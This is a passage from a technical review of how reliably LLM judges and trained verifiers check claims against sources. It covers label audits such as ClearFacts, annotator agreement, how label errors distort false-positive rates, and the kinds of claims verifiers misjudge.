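Every error rate given so far is calculated on the assumption that the human label is correct. When a label is wrong, a correct verdict counts as an error, and a verdict that repeats the annotator's mistake counts as correct.

### How often annotators agree

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that its annotators agreed on 86.1% of the facts they checked against cited segments of recordings. It puts agreement among Liu and colleagues' annotators at 82.2%.

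People agree more when the evidence is short and fixed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators matched the original label on 94% of 50 claims, but they already had the passage that the original judgment relied on. Two annotators in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 items from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts. Both found the evidence insufficient for 215 items, but they named the same kind of insufficiency for only 54.9% of those.

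Annotators disagree most on the claims they find hard. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement similar to kappa, fell to 0.38 on claims where at least one annotator reported being unsure.

Annotators make more mistakes when sources are long. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained 18 annotators to check chatbot answers against sources averaging 9,300 characters. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The final labels are therefore based on up to six votes per sentence.

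Annotators also need to know whether they are judging support or truth. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026), two people judged whether answers were factually correct and agreed with a kappa of 0.81. LLM judges agreed less with these labels. Most did worse when prompted to judge whether the reference answer supported the response, because they then rejected true details that the reference didn't mention.

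### The ClearFacts audit

Seo and colleagues checked the labels of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, Hover and CoverBench. They used language models to decide which claims people should read:

1. A language model removed claims that were too vague or subjective to check, about 42% of the total. A text-overlap filter removed another 3% that nearly copied their source.
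2. The team sampled roughly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.
3. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim and explained their verdicts. For 40% of the claims, at least one verdict contradicted the human label.
4. GPT-4o-mini checked the explanations with three separate prompts, which asked whether the explanation covered the whole claim, whether it fitted the verdict and whether each step was justified. The explanations for 344 claims passed all three checks.
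5. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344 claims together with the model's explanation. They recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

A claim counted as mislabelled if both readers accepted the reasoning and found nothing debatable, which was true of 117 of the 1,749 claims (6.7%). In 68 cases, both rejected the reasoning and found nothing debatable, so the model was wrong. The other 159 claims (9.1%) counted as ambiguous. The readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, so they reviewed conflicting answers to separate slips from real ambiguity. The corrected set is called ClearFacts, and the ambiguous claims form GrayFacts.

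| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual: the source is incomplete or indirect | 37.7% | The claim is about the photographer Terry Richardson, and the source gives only the surname. |
| Linguistic: the wording has several reasonable readings | 29.6% | The claim is that a betting company apologized for a tweet. In the source, its spokesperson calls the tweet a joke and says it meant no offense. |
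| Knowledge: the reader needs a fact from outside the source | 20.1% | The claim is that the Araona language has the Spanish "ñ". The source lists only the phonetic symbol for that sound. |
| Numerical: the verdict depends on rounding | 10.1% | The claim gives an average weight of "around 198 pounds", and the source gives 197.9. |
| Other | 2.5% | |

A labelling rule could settle some of these cases. Most hearers would accept "around 198" for 197.9, so that claim would probably count as supported under the AIS definition. The missing first name is harder. In a similar case in AttributionBench, an annotator rejected the claim that Kellie Pickler won a season of "Dancing with the Stars" because the evidence mentions only "Pickler".

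### Scores before and after the audit

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims raised every verifier's macro-F1, but by different amounts. None of the general models in the table was given examples.

| Verifier | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
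| Qwen 2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck 7B scored slightly higher than o1 on the original labels but four points lower on ClearFacts. Among the nine verifiers that Seo and colleagues ranked, it fell from second to fifth.

The number of unsupported claims fell from 873 to 693. (The paper prints the first figure as 869, but its counts for the separate datasets add up to 873.) Seo and colleagues do not break down the changes by original label, but their totals and the models' scores on GrayFacts fit only one breakdown:

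| Original label | Claims | Label kept | Label reversed | Set aside as ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 876 | 818 | 38 | 20 |
| Unsupported | 873 | 655 | 79 | 139 |

A quarter of the "unsupported" labels were therefore not upheld, compared with 7% of the "supported" ones. The breakdown also explains the very low scores on GrayFacts, which Seo and colleagues attribute to differences in how datasets label ambiguous cases. Annotators had labelled 139 of its 159 claims unsupported, while o1 accepted 136 of them and so matched the label only 15 times. MiniCheck 7B accepted 89 and matched 60 times. It had earlier outscored o1 partly because it was stricter about debatable claims, which is not obviously a fault.

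#### What this means for published false-positive rates

Some of the false positives counted in a published FPR are therefore claims with wrong or debatable labels. MiniCheck 7B's published F1 scores imply an FPR of about 28% on the original labels and about 15% on ClearFacts. Its TPR rises from 75% to 79%, so Youden's J rises from 0.47 to 0.64.

About 60% of the false positives that disappeared were on ambiguous claims. If all 159 of those claims counted as unsupported instead, the false positive rate would be about 23%. That rate is more relevant to a developer who wants a reward that discourages doubtful claims.

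The effect was larger in datasets with a smaller share of unsupported claims. In LLM-AggreFact, 10% to 27% of the claims are unsupported in the CNN summaries, ExpertQA, ClaimVerify and both parts of TofuEval. These five datasets lost 30% to 55% of their unsupported claims in the audit. The five original LLM-AggreFact datasets with a larger unsupported share lost 2% to 18%.

A constant error rate would produce this pattern. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 summaries are unsupported, and annotators catch all of them but also wrongly reject 5% of the other 950. They then label about 98 summaries unsupported, and almost half of those labels are wrong. Where most claims are unsupported, the same 5% error rate would make few of the "unsupported" labels wrong.

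The CNN summaries lost the most unsupported claims, going from 47 to 21. The FPRs of around 70% for this set in Godbole and Jia's data may therefore be largely due to its labels. ExpertQA, on which every verifier scored poorly, went from 50 unsupported claims to 29. On the 86 ExpertQA claims left in ClearFacts, MiniCheck 7B has a macro-F1 of 78.8 and o1 has 83.8. These scores support the suspicion that ExpertQA's labels are a large part of the difficulty, although the vagueness filter had also removed many of its claims; in a trial, it rejected 63 of 100.

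### Corrections that follow the models

People read a claim only if some model disagreed with its label, so the audit could only change a label towards a model's verdict. If the annotators and all four models made the same mistake, it went unnoticed. About 350 other disputed claims kept their labels without human review because GPT-4o-mini classified the disagreeing model's explanation as faulty.

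The readers also judged with an explanation in front of them that had already passed three checks for plausibility, and their instructions encouraged them to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully. They rejected the model's reasoning outright in 68 cases, which shows some independence. Seo and colleagues left the four screening models out of the ranking to avoid favoring them, but o1 comes from the same developer as two of them and may share some of their tendencies.

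Seo and colleagues found that a combined 16% of claims were mislabelled or ambiguous, but they warn against applying this figure to the full datasets because they had filtered and rebalanced the claims first. The share of ambiguous claims in the unfiltered data could well be higher.

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had already audited four of the TRUE datasets with a partly blind procedure. They took 160 examples from each dataset and had two experts review those where a panel of language models disagreed with the label. The experts saw neither the label nor the panel's verdict.

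| Dataset | Panel disagreed with label | Label judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNBM (news summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (chatbot replies) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (claims about Wikipedia edits) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The experts sided with the panel in slightly under half of the disputes, so disagreement with a language model is weak evidence of a wrong label. But when the panel's confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. The experts also found these examples difficult, agreeing on 75.7% of them (a kappa of 0.49) before discussing their differences and 93.2% afterwards.

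These corrections also changed the ranking. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. GPT-4 had an advantage because it was on the panel, but GPT-4o, which was not on the panel for these datasets, also rose, from 0.81 to 0.91. A DeBERTa model fine-tuned on other examples from the same datasets fell from 0.84 to 0.80, and from second place to eighth. It had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes, which raised its score until the experts corrected the test labels.

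#### A relabelling in the opposite direction

The annotators of RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, missed many errors. One re-annotation of 408 of its answers raised the number of passages marked as unsupported from 86 to 865. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, then reviewed the labels of 2,675 answers and found 1.68 times as many answers with unsupported content as the original annotators had.

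They too used a language model for screening, and two of the paper's authors reviewed the 1,546 answers on which it disagreed with the original annotation. They also checked 70 of the answers on which the model and the annotators agreed, and found that more than 98% were correct. This suggests that the model and the annotators rarely made the same mistake, but even one error in 70 is compatible with a true error rate of almost 8%.

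Screening with models can therefore raise or lower the number of "supported" labels, depending on whether the models are more lenient or stricter than the annotators. Yu and colleagues use a strict standard, under which anything missing from the source is unsupported even if it is true.

Unlike false alarms, errors that annotators miss put unsupported claims into the supported class, so a verifier that correctly rejects them appears to have a low TPR. Missed errors also make verifiers seem to overestimate error rates. MiniCheck 7B's apparent overestimate for Llama-2-70B's answers to the MARCO questions may therefore partly reflect errors that the annotators missed.

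### Whole pages and extracted snippets

A label that was correct given the evidence the annotator saw can be wrong given what the verifier receives. Li and colleagues point out that annotators for some AttributionBench datasets could read the whole web page, while the benchmark gives verifiers only snippets that annotators extracted from it. Annotators also usually judged an answer's claims in order, so they knew the context from earlier sentences.

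A verifier's reasonable verdict can count as an error when the human label depends on part of the page the verifier did not see. Rejecting a claim counts as a false negative if the support is elsewhere on the page, and accepting one counts as a false positive if a qualification is elsewhere. Li and colleagues trace about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 errors they examined to such mismatches, but stress that this does not mean a quarter of the labels are wrong.

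Li and colleagues' own example of a doubtful label shows that auditors make mistakes too. The annotator marked the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002 as supported. According to the snippet, by 2026 Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". Subtracting 24 from 2026 gives 2002, so the label was right, although Li and colleagues consider it impossible to reach that verdict from the snippet. Changing the label would have penalized any verifier that did the subtraction.

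### How wrong labels change a score

Suppose a verifier is right about a share a of all claims, a share e of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

If a verifier is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90) and 7% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.07), roughly the share found in the audit, its measured accuracy is 0.837 + 0.007 = 0.844, or about 84%. At the same label error rate, a perfect verifier scores 93%, and a measured accuracy of 75% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 79%.

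The FPR is more sensitive because it depends only on claims with an "unsupported" label. If a share q of those claims are really supported, then:

measured FPR = (1 − q) × FPR + q × TPR

The audit reversed 79 of 873 such labels, so q is about 0.09. For a verifier with a TPR of 0.85, a true FPR of 10% would appear as 17%, and a true FPR of 2% as 9%. Label errors can therefore make a fivefold difference in FPR between a good verifier and an excellent one look less than twofold.

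Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested what happens when the mistakes are not independent. They scored verifiers against their carefully checked labels and then against several degraded versions of those labels. The table shows the accuracy of an LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt.

| Test labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Checked labels | 73.8% |
| 15% flipped at random | 65.6% |
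| 15% replaced with labels from dissenting annotators | 68.4% or 71.6%, depending on the method |
| Labels from an LLM judge | 93.0% |

The formula predicts 66.7% for random flips, close to the measured figure. Real annotators' mistakes reduced the score less than random flips did, probably because people and verifiers tend to fail on the same difficult answers. The LLM judge's labels were only 74.9% accurate, but they raised the measured score by 19 points. The judge appears to be the same model as the verifier, without the worked examples, so the two shared most of their mistakes.

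## Which claims verifiers get wrong

A verifier's mistakes may recur on one kind of claim, which a policy could then learn to write, and an average error rate would not show this. Two research groups looked for such patterns by reading each of a language model's wrong verdicts and sorting them by cause.

### Wrong verdicts sorted by cause

Li and colleagues sorted 321 wrong verdicts that GPT-3.5 gave after writing out its reasoning. They drew 25 false positives and 25 false negatives from each of the four larger test sets in AttributionBench and took every error from the three smaller ones. They classified 66.0% of the errors as missed fine detail. In another 26.8%, annotators had seen information that the model had not, or the label was doubtful. Without those cases, missed detail accounts for nine errors in ten. The remaining 7% of the full sample include failed arithmetic, misread instructions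 and missing common knowledge.

"Fine detail" covers figures, dates and names, but also events and logical connections. In 43% of the false positives in this category, GPT-3.5 overlooked a detail of the claim, and in 41% it drew an inference that the evidence did not justify. For example, it made an unjustified inference when it accepted the claim "He was once an important member of the Party but became a traitor." The evidence describes a man who seems to have been a Party leader and "fell out of favor with the regime", which GPT-3.5 treated as equivalent to treason.

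In 46% of the false negatives, GPT-3.5 overlooked or misread a detail of the evidence, and in 39% it failed to make an inference or summary that people would find easy. The model therefore inferred too much from some sources and too little from others, which helps explain why stricter prompts mostly replaced false positives with false negatives. An instruction to infer less may correct the verdict on the traitor, but it also makes the model less likely to do the subtraction that gives George Harrison's age.

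The sample overrepresents false negatives. Li and colleagues' published error rates imply that false positives made up 71% of GPT-3.5's mistakes on the benchmark, but only 57% of the 321 mistakes in the sample.

Yue and colleagues examined all of GPT-4's errors on AttrEval-GenSearch. Their percentages are consistent with 36 errors in total: 11 from missed fine detail (30.6%), 8 from misunderstanding the task (22.2%) and 5 from faulty comparisons of numbers (13.9%). In the other 12, GPT-4 tended to overlook context in the source and may have relied on information from its training. In one case of misunderstanding the task, the claim was that Rockstar Games had not officially announced a release date for the video game GTA 6. The source supports this claim, since it gives an estimated date and notes that there is no official confirmation. GPT-4 rejected the claim because the source did not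 confirm an announcement.

Missed details account for a smaller share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3.5's, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, even with only 36 cases. But the two teams used different categories and claims, so GPT-4 was not necessarily better at detail.

Both models date from 2023, so the percentages don't apply to verifiers in use now. When a newer model stops making the most common mistake, every other cause accounts for a larger share of the remaining errors. The error categories should stay useful for longer, because any verifier has to compare details and decide how much to infer.

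Doubtful human labels probably account for a larger share of the disagreements between verifiers and human judgments than they once did. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, at least 39% of the claims on which a newer model contradicted the human label were mislabelled or ambiguous. The closest figure for GPT-3.5 is the 26.8% above.

### Partial support

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified failures in language models' claims, not errors in a verifier's verdicts. They asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation from a medical guideline to each claim. An LLM judge, deepseek-v4-flash, then checked each claim against its quotations alone. Across all 14 models, it judged 3,902 claims fully supported, 3,027 partially supported, 118 unsupported and 2 contradicted.

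Under the strict cut, 96% of the unsupported claims were partially supported, compared with 24% in the search-engine data that Liu and colleagues collected in 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from checking claims against quotations, which are much shorter than web pages and often omit evidence that the model had read. The quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the share rose to 85.1% when a judge could search for missing evidence in the guideline sections that the model had read. Even so, when a verifier checks current models' claims against short passages, few of the claims will have no support, and its false positive rate will depend almost entirely on how it treats partial support.

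Claude Opus 5 claimed that a patient should be counseled about low-dose aspirin (81 mg daily) from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supports the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the starting week, so the strict label is "unsupported". As with the airline claim, a verifier that gives the whole sentence one score may still mark it as supported because the other three parts have support.

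Most shortfalls are like this one. The judge classed 87% of all shortfalls as additions that the quotation does not cover. In 9% the claim made a recommendation stronger, for instance by changing "should" to "must", and in 4% it widened the group of patients. Longer sentences fall short more often. The quotations fully supported 59% of Claude Opus 5's claims of under 25 words but only 28% of those with 35 words or more.

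#### How often verifiers accept partial support

WiCE allows a rough estimate of how often verifiers accept partially supported claims, which make up 82% of the dataset's unsupported claims. MiniCheck 7B accepted at most 17% of these partially supported claims, and GPT-4-turbo accepted at most 31%. These upper limits assume that every false positive Godbole and Jia counted on WiCE was a partially supported claim.

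Partial support cannot fully explain high false-positive rates. GPT-4-turbo has a false-positive rate of 46.7% on ClaimVerify, which comes from Liu and colleagues' audit. If partially supported claims make up 24% of the unsupported claims there too, then even if GPT-4-turbo accepted all of them, it must also have accepted about 30% of the claims with no support. Doubtful labels may account for some of these errors.

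Training on claims with one missing fact, as in MiniCheck's synthetic data, seems to help less than expected. MiniCheck-RoBERTa is AlignScore trained further on that data, so comparing the two isolates the data's effect. Over the 14 datasets, the extra training lowered the average FPR from 37.3% to 24.4% and the average TPR from 78.4% to 71.0%, which raised Youden's J from 0.41 to 0.47. On WiCE, where partial support is most common, it lowered the FPR from 14.1% to 9.0% and the TPR from 48.7% to 42.6%, leaving J at about 0.34. The verifier became stricter on WiCE but no better at telling full from partial support. However, WiCE also has the longest sources, which both models read in chunks, so chunking may have hidden an improvement.

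LLM judges can also find partial support where people find none, as GPT-4o did at the Text Retrieval Conference. These disagreements don't matter under a strict cut, which counts both partial support and no support as unsupported.

On short quotations, a current judge can do about as well as a person. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, two authors labeled 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's kappa with them was 0.858 and 0.810, and the two authors' kappa with each other was 0.853. Other LLM judges agreed with it less closely, with a kappa over all the claims of 0.788 for GPT-5 mini and 0.647 for Grok 4.3.

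Two judges can find full support for nearly the same number of claims and still disagree about which ones. Of 527 claims by GPT-5.4, deepseek-v4-flash judged 405 fully supported and GPT-5 mini judged 402 fully supported. Their kappa was only 0.62, which implies different verdicts on about 70 claims. Neither judge rated any claim below partial support, so every disagreement was between full and partial support.

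### Copied and reworded claims

An unsupported claim can match its source in every word but one. To find out whether such claims mislead verifiers, Godbole and Jia calculated what fraction of a claim's bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) also occur in the source. For example, "born in February 1943" has three bigrams, and a source containing "in February 1943" but not "born in" has two of them. Godbole and Jia sorted the claims in LLM-AggreFact into five groups by task, then divided each group into five bands by overlap.

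In summaries and long-form answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared much of their wording with the source. All the verifiers also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. A system that accurately restates its sources in its own words would therefore score worse than one that copies them.

This pattern does not prove that verifiers count matching words. A claim that takes nearly all its words from its source can be wrong only in some small respect, and small errors are hard to catch by any method. Annotators' mistaken "unsupported" labels would also be concentrated among high-overlap claims, because a claim that repeats its source is usually supported. Seo and colleagues rejected many "unsupported" labels when they audited the summarization sets, whereas Godbole and Jia took the original labels as correct. Verifiers may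 therefore catch well over half of the true high-overlap errors.

#### Edits that keep the meaning

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, separated the effects of wording and meaning on verifiers' scores. They started with summaries in which annotators had found an error, each paired with a minimally corrected version. They then used GPT-4 to reword the summaries in ways intended to preserve their meaning. A good verifier's score should rise after the correction and change little after the rewording.

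Of the six verifiers tested, GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, came closest to responding to real corrections while ignoring harmless edits. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval, another trained verifier, were overly sensitive to harmless edits. Some verifiers' scores changed more after these edits than after real corrections. QuestEval's scores hardly changed after corrections.

MiniCheck and UniEval had particular trouble with negation. In one example, a summary saying that an author mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day was reworded to say that the author did not realize the test was not on the day they thought. Rewordings like this often lowered the score. However, the double negative makes the sentence harder for people too, and a lower score changes the verdict only if it crosses the threshold. GPT-4 may also have occasionally changed the meaning when rewording, although Ramprasad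 and Wallace believe this was rare.

Most of the verifiers also gave a faulty summary a much higher score after a sentence from the source was added, even though the error remained. Averaging scores over sentences, as AlignScore does, would produce this effect because the added sentence is supported.

In a separate test, Ramprasad and Wallace trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary hard if the network confidently misclassified it. All six verifiers did worse on the hard summaries than on those the network classified easily. QuestEval and SummaC declined the most, and MiniCheck, UniEval and GPT-4o-mini declined less. Some decline was inevitable because mislabelled summaries are likely to count as hard.

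### Knowledge from outside the source

GPT-4o-mini's scores were steady under rewording, but an LLM judge's own knowledge can also cause errors. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with ConflictBank, a dataset of true claims from Wikipedia, false variants of them, and articles rewritten to support the false variants. The judge scored both versions of each claim against both the original and rewritten articles.

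GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the article was factual and the unsupported claim was false. The rate rose to 3.1% when the article was rewritten so that the true claim was unsupported. The average score gap between supported and unsupported claims also narrowed. Prior knowledge therefore affects the model's scores, but seldom enough to make the unsupported claim score higher.

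The test probably understates the problem for citations, because the rewritten article directly contradicts the true claim. A source that doesn't address the claim, like the passage about Harrison's album, contains no such contradiction. GPT-4o tended to accept ambiguous claims that depended on outside knowledge, which suggests that judges are more lenient with such sources.

Yue and colleagues created similar conflicts by swapping names and other short answers in question-answering data. One example pairs the claim that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side with a passage edited to name John instead. On this simulated data, GPT-4's F1 for contradictory claims was 23.2, or 31.3 with three worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models most often mistook contradictions for supported claims.

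Fine-tuned models did better on the simulated contradictions, with F1 scores from 41 to 57, but they had trained on swaps made the same way. They lost this advantage on real search-engine answers, where a T5 model with 770 million parameters fell from 57.1 to 24.3 and GPT-4 scored 45.0. The T5 model had apparently learned to recognize the swaps more than to compare facts. Also, 8 of the 50 simulated labels that the team checked did not fit their examples.

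### Numbers and multi-step reasoning

Small numerical differences can also lead a judge to accept a contradiction. In an example from Yue and colleagues, a claim puts the average salary of a software engineer at Amazon at $131,930, but the cited page gives $132,147. The annotators labelled the claim contradictory. GPT-4 accepted it because the figures, which differ by less than 0.2%, were very close. The claim does not include "about", so it is wrong under a strict reading. A labelling rule could settle this and other disputes over rounding, and a developer can state one in the judge's instructions. Yue and colleagues suggest using an external tool for numerical comparisons.

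Small verifiers have more trouble with claims that require several steps. Seo and colleagues compared macro-F1 on simpler material with macro-F1 on Hover, which has multi-step claims, and CoverBench, which has tables and other complex formats. The general models had nine worked examples in their prompts.

| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact datasets | SciFact | Hover | CoverBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
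| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.7 | 89.8 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.3 | 92.2 | 78.3 | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 |

MiniCheck 7B scores 3.4 points below o1 on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, 10.4 below on Hover and 15.8 below on CoverBench. Its CoverBench score of 59.3 is not far above the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. Good performance on ordinary claims evidently does not carry over to claims that depend on tables or chains of evidence.

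Part of the gap could come from the audit, which only moved labels towards the verdicts of language models. It removed or reversed labels, cutting the number of unsupported CoverBench claims from 131 to 99. Llama 3.1 405B was one of the screening models, so its scores are the most likely to benefit. Qwen 2.5 32B is a fairer comparison because it took no part in the screening. It scores 2.7 points below MiniCheck 7B on the LLM-AggreFact datasets, but 3.4 points above it on Hover and 9.2 on CoverBench.

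Training data explains some of MiniCheck's weakness, since Seo and colleagues raised a similar model's scores on both sets by training it on multi-step examples when they built ClearCheck. Model size probably matters too. o1 dates from 2024 and current frontier models reason far better, so 75.1 is unlikely to be the highest score an LLM judge can reach.

Macro-F1 does not show whether these mistakes are mainly false positives or false negatives. An average over CoverBench also does not separate errors in arithmetic from errors in unit conversion or table reading. Li and colleagues' classification of errors suggests that false negatives are common when a supported claim requires inference, but GPT-3.5 also accepted unsupported claims after a faulty inference.

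### Evidence spread across a long source

Chunking can separate the pieces of evidence that a claim depends on. Godbole and Jia measured the effect of chunking by running MiniCheck 7B twice on sources of more than 500 words, first on the whole source and then in chunks of about 500 tokens. Because the model is the same, any consistent difference comes from chunking. The table shows six of the 12 datasets and the average of all 12.

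| Dataset | TPR, whole source | TPR, chunks | FPR, whole source | FPR, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 84.4% | 63.3% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| RAGTruth, Yelp data | 80.9% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 14.1% |
| AggreFact, CNN | 92.3% | 83.0% | 75.6% | 62.2% |
| TofuEval, interviews | 91.6% | 83.8% | 47.5% | 39.8% |
| ExpertQA | 65.2% | 58.4% | 41.3% | 37.3% |
| LFQA | 94.3% | 92.0% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| Average of 12 | 86.5% | 79.3% | 35.7% | 31.0% |

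Chunking lowered the TPR on all 12 datasets. The FPR fell on 11 and stayed the same on the other. On average, the TPR fell by 7.1 points and the FPR by 4.7, so Youden's J declined only from 0.51 to 0.48. For most datasets, chunking therefore acted much like a stricter threshold. On AggreFact's CNN summaries, it raised J from 0.17 to 0.21.

WiCE is the exception, because its TPR fell by 21 points, which reduced J from 0.71 to 0.54. A developer who tested chunking only on LFQA, where the TPR fell by 2.3 points, would miss this loss.

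Chunking did not raise the FPR on any dataset. This is evidence against the concern that it produces false positives by cutting off a later qualification or by giving an unsupported claim more chances to pass. Both effects may still cause individual false positives, but chunking prevented more than it caused. The sources were also fairly short. WiCE's average about 1,700 words, or four to five chunks, and a book or a long report would have many more.

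Godbole and Jia tested whether scattered evidence explains why splitting a source into chunks changes a verifier's verdicts. They compared each claim's overlap with the whole source to its overlap with the best single chunk. If the overlap with the whole source is higher, the claim's wording draws on more than one chunk. For such claims, chunking turned an acceptance into a rejection more than 10% of the time on 8 of 11 datasets, and a rejection into an acceptance less than 5% of the time on all 11. When one chunk contained all the matching wording, verdicts changed less than 10% of the time on 9 of the 11 datasets.

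The remedy is a verifier that can read the whole source, although long sources remain harder even then. If the source must be split into chunks, low overlap between the claim and the best chunk can flag rejections that a person or a long-context model should check.

### Error types by direction and evidence

The directions in this table assume the strict cut, under which accepting a partially supported claim is a false positive.

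| Type of claim | Usual error | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns on a fine detail or an inference | Both | 66% of 321 coded GPT-3.5 errors | Good for GPT-3.5, weak for current models |
| Partially supported | False positive | On WiCE, MiniCheck 7B accepts at most 17% and GPT-4-turbo at most 31% | Moderate: upper limits from one dataset |
| Unsupported but copies most of its wording | False positive | About half accepted in summaries and long-form answers | Moderate: five verifiers, but many doubtful labels |
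| Supported but heavily paraphrased | False negative | Lower TPR for all five verifiers | Moderate: rewording tests show the same weakness in some verifiers |
| True but in conflict with the source | False positive | Wrong order in 3.1% of pairs, up from 0.2% | Good for GPT-4o-mini, untested for silent sources |
| Gives a slightly different number | False positive in the published example | Faulty comparisons caused about 5 of 36 GPT-4 errors | Weak: very few cases |
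| Needs several steps or a table | Not reported | MiniCheck 7B trails o1 by 10 to 16 points of macro-F1 | Fairly good: large gaps, but language models helped to select the labels for correction |
| Combines distant parts of a chunked source | False negative | TPR down 7 points on average and 21 on WiCE | Strong for MiniCheck 7B: same model with and without chunks |

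## Agreement with people on research reports and web citations

The claims in the benchmarks are mostly several years old, and most of their sources are short. A few recent studies have used LLM judges to check citations from current research agents and search systems, then had people label some of the same claims. Their samples range from 50 to about 200 claims. None tested an NLI model, AlignScore or MiniCheck in this way.

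Raw agreement between automatic judges and people ranges from 69% to 95% of claims. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the studies chose claims and what they counted as support.

### Claims from scientific reports

The lowest figure comes from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), which examined a benchmark for AI-written reports on computer science questions. The benchmark's judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads a section of a report, lists its claims and decides whether the excerpts cited for each claim fully support it. Fifteen researchers in language processing and AI assessed 80 claims with their cited excerpts. They were to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect.

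The judge and the researchers agreed on whether a claim was fully supported for 69% of the claims, and on whether a single citation supported its claim in 75% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, the judge accepted the claim and the researcher did not.

These percentages correspond to about 25 disagreements, of which 21 were false positives (more than a quarter of all the claims) and 4 were false negatives. The FPR depends on how many claims the researchers marked as not fully supported. If they marked half of the 80, the FPR was 53%. It cannot have been below 28%, because the researchers accepted at least the 4 claims that the judge wrongly rejected, which leaves at most 76 that they did not accept. Because the sample is small, the 69% agreement rate could be off by ten points either way.

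Claims from one system, the research assistant Elicit, lowered agreement between the judge and the researchers, who often found those claims confusing. Without them, agreement rises to 75% on full support and 81% on single citations. If Elicit supplied a sixth of the claims, for example, the judge and the researchers would have agreed on full support for only about 40% of Elicit's claims.

The first step of the AIS procedure would have set unclear claims aside. Here the researchers could skip a claim, but their instructions discouraged it. A reader who can't tell what a claim means has good reason not to call it fully supported, while a judge may accept it on one plausible reading. The higher figures therefore measure more fairly how well the judge handles clear claims. The lower figures matter more for training, since a policy can also write unclear claims.

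Agreement is also lower when people and the judge assess different claims. In an earlier round, Hwang and colleagues let experts pick five to eight central claims from each report, while the judge selected its own. The experts and the judge agreed on which of two reports had better citation recall in 63% of comparisons, and in 53% when the experts had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people with deeper expertise have more specific expectations about support. But the ten-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons.

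### Samples drawn by the judge's own verdicts

Unsupported claims can be rare, so to get enough of them, researchers often sample from the claims that the judge rejected. Zhang and colleagues, for example, labelled 70 clinical claims by hand, choosing 30 that deepseek-v4-flash had judged fully supported by their quotations, 30 that it had judged partially supported and 10 that it had judged unsupported or contradicted. Both annotators considered all 30 accepted claims fully supported. Of the 40 rejected claims, the first annotator considered 4 fully supported and the second considered 6.

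A sample of this kind directly shows what share of the accepted claims are sound, here 30 out of 30. It does not directly show the TPR or the FPR, because the judge's verdicts determined how many claims of each kind went into it. To recover those rates, each group has to count in proportion to its size in the full dataset. For the first annotator, the calculation is:

1. The judge accepted 3,902 claims. None of the 30 in the sample was unsupported, so the estimate is 3,902 supported claims and no unsupported ones.
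2. It judged 3,027 claims partially supported. The annotator considered 4 of 30 fully supported, which scales up to about 404 supported and 2,623 unsupported claims.
3. It judged 120 claims unsupported or contradicted. The annotator considered none of the 10 fully supported, so all 120 count as unsupported.

The TPR is then 3,902 / (3,902 + 404), or 91%, and the FPR is 0 / 2,743, or 0%. Without reweighting, the TPR would be 30/34, or 88%. For the second annotator, reweighting raises the TPR from 83% to 88%.

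In general, let r be the share of all claims that the judge accepts, p the share of accepted claims that people find supported, and q the share of rejected claims that people find supported. Then:

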